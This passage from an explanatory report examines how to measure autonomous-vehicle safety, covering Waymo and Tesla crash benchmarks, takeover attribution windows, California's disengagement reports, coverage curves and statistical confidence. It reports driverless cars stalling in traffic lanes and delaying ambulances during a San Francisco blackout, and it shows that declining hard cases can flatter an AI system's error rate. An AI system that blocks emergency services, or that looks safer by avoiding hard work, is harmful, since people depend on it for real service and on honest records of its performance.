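On a logarithmic scale, which suits these factors because they multiply, the area accounts for about 82 percent of the gap, the mix of streets for 11 percent and the study period for 7 percent.

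The study period matters because official mileage jumped suspiciously in 2024. Human driving on surface streets in the San Francisco area supposedly rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, while the number of injury crashes barely changed. Including 2024 therefore lowers the average injury crash rate per mile.

The difference in area matters most. The IIHS figure covers a much wider region than the city where Waymo drove, so both rates could be correct. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the local rate of 5.8 falls to about 3.9. If an eighth of the area's surface-street driving took place in the city, a rate of about 1.0 in the rest of the area would produce the overall IIHS rate of 1.4 for 2022.

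This breakdown is approximate. The factor of 2.8 for area also includes every other difference between the IIHS data and Waymo's early benchmark, such as Waymo's exclusion of large trucks and how each team identified freeways. The factor of 1.16 for street mix also includes any changes Waymo has made to its data since 2023. The close match in Los Angeles, which uses the same state's crash records, suggests that general differences in method are small, although Waymo's reweighting could be offsetting a difference there.

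IIHS's results also suggest that the area is the main cause. The 35 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes in San Francisco was about half as large as those in Phoenix and Los Angeles. If the San Francisco comparison used Kusano and colleagues' local police-reported rate of 5.9 instead of the wider area's 2.40, the reduction would be 74 percent, in line with the other two cities.

Teoh and colleagues argue that the wider area is a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout it. It is also easy to define consistently across cities, whereas a county rate without freeways would require assumptions about how several mileage tables fit together. Using a standard area gives researchers less freedom to choose one that makes the results look better. Human mileage is also harder to estimate for a small map cell than for a whole region, so errors in the estimate could inflate Waymo's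 benchmark.

The argument for the narrower area is that a benchmark should compare the system with human drivers on the streets where it drove, because a person driving in an Oakland suburb faces different risks from a robotaxi in downtown San Francisco. This argument is stronger if the question is whether Waymo drives better than people on the same streets, and the IIHS comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

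An evaluator can still check how much the result depends on the choice of benchmark. With the corrected IIHS rate of 1.87, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 64 percent in San Francisco instead of 90, and 71 percent overall instead of 82. Airbag crashes provide another check because they need no correction for underreporting in Waymo's method, and Waymo's benchmark for them is only 1.5 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's airbag crash rate in San Francisco is 84 percent lower than the human rate.

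### How a 43 percent advantage shrank to 10

Adjustment makes Waymo look better because its cars drive in harder conditions than the average person. For Tesla's Autopilot, it did the opposite.

Starting in 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for miles driven per crash. Cars using Autopilot went 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes as cars driven manually with active safety features. Goodall analyzed the reports through March 2021 and calculated that they implied a 43 percent lower crash rate with Autopilot. Tesla did not break the figures down by road type, although it recommended Autopilot mainly for freeways at the time.

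Goodall took the missing breakdown from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. In that study, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. Goodall treated those roads as freeways. In the camera study of ordinary drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

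These numbers show how much of the advantage the roads could explain. If the freeway crash rate is 1, a driver of constant skill would have these rates on the two mixes:

Autopilot's roads: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Manual drivers' roads: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The choice of roads alone would make Autopilot's crash rate look 37 percent lower than the manual rate, or 0.63 times as high. Its reported rate was 0.57 times the manual rate. Dividing 0.57 by 0.63 gives about 0.90, which matches Goodall's finding that Autopilot's crash rate was 10 percent lower after adjusting for roads.

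The result depends on how much safer freeways are, which varies with crash severity. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which it said covered nearly any crash at about 12 miles per hour or more. Goodall judged that the camera study's "severe" and "police-reportable" crashes, combined, were the closest match. If we use only severe crashes, which were 1.83 times as frequent off freeways, Autopilot's advantage is about 15 percent. If we use only airbag crashes, which were slightly more frequent on freeways, the adjustment slightly increases Autopilot's advantage, to about 47 percent. But the camera study recorded only about nine airbag crashes after weighting, far too few to give a reliable ratio.

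Goodall raises a similar objection to a 2020 reanalysis by Templeton, which adjusted Tesla's figures using national death rates. Freeway crashes happen at higher speeds and are more often deadly, so death rates can overstate the overall risk of crashing on a freeway.

Goodall also estimated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the reported crash rates by 11 percent. The adjustment would matter in a comparison with the general public, but Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear for Goodall to make one.

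### What adjustment cannot fix

An evaluator can adjust only for conditions that someone recorded. Goodall could adjust for freeway driving but not for traffic. Suppose heavy traffic doubles the crash rate and was present for 20 percent of Autopilot's miles and 35 percent of manual miles. Autopilot's crash rate would then be 11 percent lower for that reason alone (1.20 ÷ 1.35 = 0.89), which is enough to account for all of its remaining advantage.

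An unrecorded difference in conditions is less likely to explain a large advantage than a small one. Waymo's human benchmark implies 5.6 times as many injury crashes as its cars had. A single unrecorded condition could account for that whole difference only if it multiplied the crash rate by at least 5.6. It would need an even stronger effect if it were present for some Waymo miles or absent for some human miles. Several smaller problems could still add up, particularly if the San Francisco benchmark is also too high.

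Adjustment also fails when a system has no exposure in one of the strata, as with A on snow-covered roads. A statistical model can hide this problem because it usually produces an estimate anyway. For example, an analyst with no city data for B might notice that A's crash rate is three times as high in cities as on highways and assume the same for B. The model would then predict a city rate of 4.5 from B's highway rate of 1.5. The true rate in the example is 4.0, but nobody could discover the error without city data for B.

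Tesla did not publish separate crash rates for Autopilot on and off freeways, so Goodall had to assume that the ratio of 2.01 for ordinary drivers also applied to Autopilot. If Autopilot was much worse than people at driving on ordinary streets, the adjusted figure would be too favorable to it.

To make such gaps visible, an evaluator can list each system's exposure in every stratum next to the adjusted result.

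## Accounting for supervision, handovers and refusals

A system's failure rate falls when hard cases are left out of its record, even if the system hasn't improved. A person may step in before a mistake becomes a crash, users may switch the system on only where the work is easy, and the system may refuse a case or stop partway through. In driving, adjusting for road type and weather doesn't fix this, because someone else may have handled the hardest moments on a given street.

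### The supervisor's share of the credit

When a human driver supervises a system, most crashes need two failures. The system makes a dangerous error, and the driver doesn't catch it:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses

Suppose one driving feature makes 10 dangerous errors per million miles and its drivers miss 5 percent of them, which gives 0.5 crashes. A rival makes only 2 errors, but its drivers have come to trust it and miss 30 percent, which gives 0.6. The feature with five times as many errors has the better crash record. If both companies removed the driver and every error led to a crash, the rates would be 10 and 2. (The formula leaves out crashes that drivers cause by taking over badly.)

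Tesla makes a similar point in its own favor in its European application. It attributes the safety of FSD (Supervised) partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the monitoring that keeps the driver attentive, and argues that the system should not be judged on its maneuvers alone. That is fair if the question is whether people are safe using the product, but the same record can't show how the software would drive alone. Tesla also reports more than 793,000 test miles in eight European countries without a collision that it blames on the system. Those miles come from its engineering fleet, whose drivers may catch errors that an ordinary owner would miss.

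Driverless cars get human help too. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 testing rules, distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car advice or a new goal while it keeps driving itself. An evaluator should subtract a remote driver's miles from the system's total. Remote assistance is harder to account for because the car is still driving, so the useful measures are how often the cars request help and what they do when nobody responds.

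When the record includes takeovers, an evaluator can test how much they affect the result. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, studied Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco over 1.24 million miles. They blamed Waymo for 5 of 21 crashes and did not count 14 disengagements as collisions. The table shows how the result changes if some of those 14 would have become crashes without the disengagement.

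| | All crashes where the driver was at fault | Those with a meaningful risk of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Human ride-hail drivers | One per 31,000 miles | One per 170,000 miles |
| Waymo, ignoring the disengagements | One per 248,000 miles | One per 620,000 miles |
| Waymo, if all 14 had become such crashes | One per 65,000 miles | One per 78,000 miles |

Waymo does better than human ride-hail drivers when all crashes are counted, even under the harshest assumption. For crashes with a risk of injury, its advantage disappears if 6 of the 14 would have involved such a risk. That seems unlikely, but the result depends on this number. The human figures are also rough, since they assume that the ride-hail driver was at fault in half of the crashes.

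### Five seconds or thirty

When a driver takes over and then crashes, evaluators must decide whether to attribute the crash to the system or the driver. They usually count it against the system if the takeover happened within a set time before the crash. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds, while Tesla's public safety figures for FSD use 5. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds and 440 feet in 5. In a June letter to NHTSA, released by the Office of Senator Edward Markey, senators object that dangerous driving by the system can force a driver to take over moments before a collision.

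In an invented example, a fleet drives 100 million miles with a feature on and 100 million with it off. In 15 crashes, the driver takes control 5 to 30 seconds before impact.

| | 5-second window | 30-second window |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes assigned to the feature | 50 | 65 |
| Crashes assigned to manual driving | 115 | 100 |
| **Feature compared with manual driving** | **57% lower** | **35% lower** |

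The window matters twice here, because each crash that leaves the feature's record goes into the manual record it is compared with.

A longer window isn't necessarily fairer, because it can also count crashes unrelated to the takeover. A driver who switches the feature off at a highway exit and hits a mailbox 25 seconds later has probably made an unrelated mistake. An evaluator can estimate how many such crashes to expect. Suppose drivers in the example take over 10 million times and cover about a fifth of a mile between the 5th and the 30th second. They would drive about 2 million miles in total, which should produce about 2 crashes at the manual rate of 1 per million miles. The fleet had 15, so most of them were probably related to the takeover or the situation that prompted it. If such data aren't available, it is best to report the result for both windows.

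A time window for counting crashes, however long, misses any crash that is never recorded. According to the senators' letter, Tesla may receive no automatic report of a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications equipment.

### When users choose the easy stretches

Drivers of supervised cars decide when to switch the system on. Suppose half the miles in a city are easy and have 1 crash per million miles, and half are hard and have 4, whether the person or the system is driving. Drivers use the system for 80 percent of the easy miles and 20 percent of the hard ones.

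Feature on: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

Feature off: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4

The feature appears to cut crashes by 53 percent even though it drives exactly as well as the people do. Limiting the comparison to city streets doesn't correct this, because all of these miles are in the city.

The bias can also change between software versions. Tesla attributes the growing share of FSD driving on local streets to the release of version 13 at the end of 2024. A better version could have a higher crash rate if its improvement leads owners to trust it on harder streets.

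One remedy is to compare all the driving of people who have the feature with all the driving of similar people who don't, regardless of when the feature was on. Medical researchers do the same when they compare everyone assigned a drug with everyone assigned a placebo, whether or not they took it. Ideally, the company would offer a free trial of the feature to randomly chosen owners. The drawback is that including miles driven without the feature makes its effect harder to detect. If people use a feature for a quarter of their miles and it cuts crashes during those miles by 40 percent, their total crashes fall by only about 10 percent.

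The other remedy is to test on fixed routes, so that the driver doesn't choose the road. Tesla ran more than 230,000 scenario tests this way in six European cities and reports no safety-critical events. The system passed 98.9 percent of 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed about 77. An evaluator judging the software apart from its driver would want to know how many of those failures ended in a takeover. Tesla also picked the routes, so its own selection could still bias the results.

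### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California kept the best-known public record of takeovers. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies testing automated cars to report each *disengagement*. It defined this as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Many people ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

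The companies and the regulator all rejected that use. In Claims Journal (2020), Waymo complained that the metric did not "distinguish its performance from others", and a DMV spokesman said the reports were not meant to compare companies. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, even though Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen 134 percent in a year.

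The reports could not be used to rank companies, partly because developers chose their own test routes and partly because the legal definition of a disengagement depended on judgment about what safety required. Suppose two companies with identical software each meet 100 doubtful situations. One tells its test drivers to take over at the first doubt and reports 100 disengagements. The other tells them to wait and reports 30. The more careful company looks about three times worse, and it could lower its count by telling its drivers to wait, which would make its testing less safe.

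The reports also covered only some kinds of driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), they left out simulation, private roads, other states, and systems below Level 3, such as FSD (Supervised). They also left out driving under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service. When a company moved its most reliable driving from testing into commercial service, its reports no longer included those miles.

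A company's disengagements can still help show its own progress. Jäger and colleagues found that disengagements caused by software problems in a group of Waymo test cars fell sharply after about six months, while those caused by perception problems did not. Even this evidence is uncertain, because they did not know which software versions the cars were running.

In April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with several other measures. These are the main ones for companies that test on public roads:

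| Measure | What companies must report |
|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver took over because of a failure, with the time, place and cause, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened |
| Immobilizations | Each time a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to drive or retrieve it, with the minutes it was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle |
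| Hard braking | Each sharp drop in speed of about 7 miles per hour or more on roads with limits of at least 35, and what object, if any, the system was braking for |
| Mileage | Each car's autonomous miles every month, with and without a test driver |

Companies must also pass on notices from police about traffic violations. In February, the DMV proposed to collect data on failures, immobilizations and mileage from commercial services as well.

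The new measures are better suited to safety questions, but they won't settle rankings. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary takeovers. The replacement, which industry commenters had asked for, covers only takeovers in response to a malfunction or degraded performance. If the software is working as designed but is about to make a bad turn, a company may decide that no failure occurred. The change therefore removes many harmless takeovers from the record, but perhaps also some that would have revealed safety problems.

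Another gap is that companies don't have to break down their mileage by location, though they must give the coordinates of each failure to within about 11 meters. An evaluator can therefore map where a company's cars failed but can't calculate their failure rate on downtown streets, for example.

### Coverage and the risk-coverage curve

A system's record can also lack hard cases because the system doesn't attempt them. When Waymo suspended freeway rides in November, it avoided any crashes on those rides, but the passengers still had to travel another way.

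*Coverage* is the share of cases that a system handles itself instead of declining or handing over. Computer scientists study it under the name *selective prediction*. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 when a machine reading printed characters should reject one instead of guessing. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyzed the trade-off using two quantities:

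coverage = cases handled ÷ all cases offered

risk = errors ÷ cases handled

Most such systems give each case a confidence score and decline those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk. Plotting the risk at every level of coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*, and a single published error rate is only one point on it.

Suppose two systems check insurance claims. Checker A handles 95 percent of claims and gets 4 percent of those wrong, while Checker B handles 70 percent and gets 1.5 percent wrong. B seems more accurate, but their full curves might look like this:

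| Coverage | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | **4.0%** | 6.0% |
| 70% | 1.0% | **1.5%** |

The published figures are in bold. A is better at both levels of coverage, and B looks better only because it attempts fewer claims.

An insurer has to settle every claim, so it also needs to know what happens to the rest. Suppose people handle the claims that the checkers pass on, and get a share *h* of them wrong. The total error rates at the published settings are:

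A: 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × h = 3.8% + 0.05h

B: 0.70 × 1.5% + 0.30 × h = 1.05% + 0.30h

B gives the better total only while h is below 11 percent.

| People's error rate on passed-on claims | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.05% | 2.55% |
| 11% | 4.35% | 4.35% |
| 20% | 4.80% | 7.05% |

The insurer needs to measure people's errors on the claims that each checker passes on. If people err on 5 percent of ordinary claims, that figure would favor B, but their error rate on the claims they receive may be different. The checker passes on the claims where its confidence is lowest, and a smudged form or a contradictory story can confuse people as well. The person may also get the case late and without context, like a driver who has two seconds to understand why the car is handing over control. Other claims are hard only for the machine, such as a form in an unfamiliar layout that any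 clerk could read.

It should do this separately for A and B, because they pass on different kinds of claims. A passes on only its most doubtful 5 percent, while B's 30 percent probably includes many easier ones. If people got 20 percent of A's passed-on claims wrong and 12 percent of B's, the total error rates would be 4.80 percent for A and 4.65 percent for B. B would still be slightly ahead, but people would have to handle six times as many claims.

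A system's curve depends on how well it recognizes its own likely mistakes. A checker that errs on 6 percent of all claims could reach zero errors at 94 percent coverage if it declined exactly the claims it would get wrong. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) break down the gap between this ideal and real systems. They find that adjusting confidence scores to match actual accuracy often does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes which cases the system ranks as most doubtful. They also list changes in the incoming data as a cause, so a curve measured in one domain may not hold in another.

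### An eye test that can decline

IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and it does so without a doctor reading them. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the system in 2018 based on a trial in primary care clinics, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

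Specialists graded the eyes of 852 patients. The system gave a result for 819 of them and none for the other 33, so its coverage was 96 percent. It flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (its *specificity*).

Those figures leave out the 33. If disease was as common among them as among the others, about 8 had it and 25 did not. The results then depend on how we count them:

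| Patients without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87% | 90% |
| Counted as failures | 84% | 86% |
| Counted as referrals to a specialist | 88% | 86% |

The last row is closest to what should happen in practice, since a patient whose photographs can't be read needs to see an eye doctor. Under that policy, declining lowers the system's specificity somewhat but not its sensitivity. If those patients never see an eye doctor, the middle row is more accurate, and the sensitivity falls just below the trial's minimum of 85 percent. It could be lower still if eyes that are hard to photograph are more likely to be diseased.

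Coverage can be much worse outside a trial. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes the use of a different system, from Google, in clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images in its first six months. Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean another trip on another day.

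### When stopping does harm

For a claims checker, declining a case costs time and money. A car that declines to continue may be standing in a traffic lane.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

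Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. On the day of a major power failure, the company said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The outage also knocked out cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) identified the danger of cars losing contact with their remote helpers. Remote support that works well on a normal day may fail when a whole fleet needs it at once, and the average number of requests per mile does not measure this risk.

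Later, according to a report cited in the senators' June letter, five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that Texas will require companies to have licenses and emergency response plans after similar obstructions. In July, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that their makers find a solution, according to Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*. California now requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to the California DMV.

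A car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything doesn't appear in crash data, so an evaluator has to count stops separately. California's immobilization reports should help, but their definition, read strictly, covers only cars that someone must retrieve or drive away. It leaves out a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then moves off by itself. Of the 1,500 cars that stalled in the blackout, the reports might have included little more than the 63 retrievals. Minutes of blocked lane per million miles would be a better measure, with a separate count of delayed emergency responses.

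Stops and crashes can point in different directions. Suppose one service has 0.7 injury crashes and 30 lane-blocking stops per million miles, and another has 1.0 and 5. Nobody has an agreed exchange rate between the two kinds of harm, but an evaluator can calculate where the ranking changes:

0.3 fewer injury crashes ÷ 25 more stops = 0.012

The first service does less harm overall if it takes more than about 83 average stops to do as much harm as one injury crash. A city might accept that ratio for stops on quiet streets at night but not for stops outside a fire station.

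This calculation treats every stop as equally harmful, but stops that happen together are worse. Fifteen hundred cars stalling one at a time over a year would be a nuisance, but the same number stalling on one evening can block streets that ambulances need. An evaluator should therefore report both the yearly rate and the largest number of cars stuck at the same time.

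## Judging whether there is enough evidence, and whether it carries over to a new domain

An evaluator can count the right events, choose the right exposure and adjust for conditions, and still have too few crashes to rank the systems. A fleet whose true rate is one crash per million miles will sometimes drive a million miles without a crash and sometimes have three. The evaluator has to work out how large a difference luck alone could produce, and then whether a rate measured in one set of conditions helps predict the rate in another.

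### What a handful of crashes can show

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. A fleet that averages *m* crashes over some distance has this probability of having exactly *k*:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

A 95 percent confidence interval contains the averages that fit the observed count reasonably well. If the true average were at the lower end of the interval, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of seeing the observed count or a higher one. If it were at the upper end, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of seeing the observed count or a lower one.

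| Crashes counted | 95% interval for the average | Interval as a percentage of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–3.7 | – |
| 2 | 0.24–7.2 | 12–361% |
| 10 | 4.8–18.4 | 48–184% |
| 100 | 81–122 | 81–122% |

Dividing the interval by the miles driven gives an interval for the crash rate.

For a record with no crashes there is a shortcut called the *rule of three*. The chance of no crashes is e^(−m), which falls to 5 percent when m is about 3. If a fleet has no crashes in n miles, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 3/n. (The table has 3.7 because its intervals leave 2.5 percent at each end, while the rule leaves 5 percent at one end.)

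A small record can establish little, as Waymo's in Austin shows. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's police-reportable crash rate there was 3 percent higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. That is 3.6 crashes per million miles, with an interval of about 0.4 to 13, compared with a human rate of 3.48. Waymo's true rate could therefore have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Human drivers would have had an average of 1.93 crashes over that distance. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate, and with three, 55 percent higher. Even if Waymo's true rate in Austin was 68 percent below the human rate, as it was overall, it had about a 13 percent chance of having two or more crashes.

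Neither crash injured anyone, but that doesn't show much either. By the rule of three, Waymo's injury-crash rate in Austin could have been as high as 5.4 per million miles (3 ÷ 0.555), compared with the human rate of 1.42.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, 38 times as many. Waymo's published rates imply 11 injury crashes there, compared with about 68 expected from human drivers. The interval for Waymo's injury crash rate is now 0.26 to 0.93 per million miles, and its upper end is 71 percent below the human benchmark of 3.25.

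More data on human drivers would barely narrow these intervals. In Waymo's example, there are 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark exceeds 100 million miles, adding more miles has almost no effect, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 34 crashes. The intervals reflect only chance, though, and more data would not correct a benchmark built from streets unlike those Waymo drives on.

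Ranking two AI systems takes more data than comparing one with human drivers, because both crash counts are uncertain. Suppose two fleets each drive 10 million miles on the same streets, and one has 10 crashes while the other has 18. If they were equally safe, a gap at least that large would still occur about 18 percent of the time. With 100 and 180 crashes, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

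### How many miles it takes

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that showing automated cars to be safe would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some cases hundreds of billions (cited in Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

The US has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 238 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A fleet that has some deaths needs more miles, and the number grows as its advantage shrinks.

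The next table applies the same reasoning to several kinds of crash. The human rates for the first three come from Waymo's benchmarks, and the rate for fatal crashes from Teoh and colleagues' data. The last two columns give the miles a system must drive to have at least about an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that its crash rate is lower than the human rate.

| Crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crashes | If the true rate is 80% lower | If it is 20% lower |
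|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.7 million | 38 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3.9 million | 89 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 30 million | 690 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | 290 million | 6.5 billion |

Waymo's 271 million miles are enough to detect even a small reduction in injuries and airbag deployments, and a large reduction in serious injuries. They are slightly too few to detect a reduction in deaths, even if Waymo's true rate is 80 percent below the human rate.

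### Waymo's record on deaths

At least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo car. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another car. Shaban reported that it was the first fatal collision in the US involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit and killed the motorcyclist, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

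Only the first two happened within the places and dates that the 271 million miles cover. Waymo counts three crashes with a serious injury or death in those miles, so no more than three can have been fatal. Average drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes at the human rate in the table, but they would have two or fewer by luck about 6 percent of the time. The interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate of 2.2, so the record so far suggests that Waymo has an advantage but doesn't establish it.

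Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test deaths separately, and no published study appears to have done so. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. That would give an evaluator a good chance of detecting a reduction in deaths of about a third. Waymo would reach 2 billion miles in about eight years at its June rate of 4 million miles a week, or sooner if it grows as planned.

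With so few deaths, who looks safer can depend on the method of counting. Zipper's article compared Waymo's two fatal crashes in its first 127 million miles with the US average of one death per 80 million miles, and reported that Waymo had the higher death rate. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that this comparison makes Waymo look worse because it counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes for Waymo but deaths for human drivers.

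| Method | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fatal crashes, all drivers' deaths | One per 64 million miles | One per 80 million miles | 26% higher |
| Fatal-crash involvements for both | One per 64 million miles | One per 56 million miles | 12% lower |
| Each death divided among the vehicles involved | One per 270 million miles | One per 80 million miles | 70% lower |

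The second and third methods are consistent, and Koopman favors the third. The objection to the first is correct, but two crashes are too few to support any of the percentages. The interval for involvement in two crashes over 127 million miles runs from one per 18 million miles to one per 525 million.

### Why the result for serious injuries is firmer

Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, and average drivers would have had about 58 over the same miles. The interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's rate is between 85 and 99 percent lower. Even if the human benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would be at least 70 percent. The result is firm because the difference is large and because such crashes are about ten times as common as fatal ones.

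The Argument contends that when deaths are too rare to study, one should look at more common outcomes, and that far fewer serious injuries are good grounds for expecting fewer deaths. That is a reasonable inference, but deaths may not fall by as much as serious injuries. Roughly one in ten of these serious crashes would be fatal for human drivers, while two of Waymo's three presumably were. Waymo would then have had two fatal crashes where human drivers would have had about six, and one nonfatal serious crash where they would have had about 52. Three crashes are too few to support a theory, and the two human rates come from different sources. Still, a driving system may be much better at avoiding its own mistakes than at escaping a speeding driver who hits it from behind.

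Simulation offers some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal deaths from mistakes that the software would make and people wouldn't.

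### What happens when the data are divided

Dividing a record by condition leaves fewer crashes in each part, which makes each part's crash rate less certain. With ten equal parts, the uncertainty interval for each part's rate is about three times as wide, relative to the rate, as the interval for the whole record.

In Phoenix, Waymo's police-reportable crash rate per million miles was 3.05 in 2021, zero in 2022, 1.53 in 2023 and 0.96 in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. But Waymo drove only 454,000 miles there in 2022, so by the rule of three its true rate that year could have been as high as 6.6, well above the human rate of 4.21. The 2021 rate is based on a single crash.

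Splitting results by condition also produces false alarms. If a system is exactly as safe as its benchmark and an evaluator tests it in 20 separate conditions, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. Choosing a few conditions in advance, for good reasons, is better than searching through many for a surprising result.

New software raises the same problem. Koopman suggested to Zipper that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad release could make the cars suddenly dangerous. Waymo pools all its versions and points out that splitting them would weaken the statistics. With full resets, a company that often updates its software would never have enough miles to support any conclusion about deaths. But a pooled record could hide a recent decline in safety for a long time. If a fleet with 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles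 doubled its crash rate for the next 10 million, its overall rate would rise by only about 4 percent. An evaluator can report the most recent period beside the total, using frequent events such as injury crashes.

### When the conditions change

A system's crash rate can change in a new domain because some familiar condition is more common there, or because the domain has conditions the system has rarely encountered.

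The first takes only arithmetic. As in direct standardization, the evaluator applies the system's rate in each condition to the new place's mix of conditions, assuming that the system drives as well in each condition there as it did in the original place.

In statistics, the study of when such a calculation is valid is called *transportability*. According to this theory, an evaluator needs to measure only the conditions that both affect the system's crash rate and are more common in one place than the other.

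Calculations based on a system's past record don't help in judging how it will handle conditions that were rare or absent in that record. The Beat DFW's *Dallas Barely Trusted Robot Cars, Now They're Being Recalled* reports that 3,791 Waymo cars were recalled because a software flaw could let them drive into flooded roads, a major concern in Texas. A long record in a dry city like Phoenix would include few chances to discover such a flaw. Waymo's record is also limited at higher speeds. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transportation center Mcity, told Zipper that Waymo had driven mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less.

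### Blending a fleet's record with other data

An insurer can't wait for millions of miles before it sets a price for a fleet in a new city. Actuaries handle thin records with *credibility theory*, which blends a fleet's own crash rate with the rate of a wider group:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate

Z = own miles ÷ (own miles + K)

The credibility weight, Z, rises from 0 toward 1 as the fleet drives more. K is the mileage at which the two rates count equally. K is larger when a fleet's rate varies widely from one period to the next, and smaller when the underlying rates of the group's members differ widely from each other.

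*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a June 2026 paper by Doyeon Jang, applies this to 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. These are all crashes covered by the federal reporting order, including minor ones, so the rates are much higher than those for injuries. In Phoenix, Waymo had 2.90 per million miles over 46.6 million miles, compared with 5.59 for the four cities together. K works out at about 56 million miles, so:

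Z = 46.6 ÷ (46.6 + 56) = 0.455

estimate = 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37

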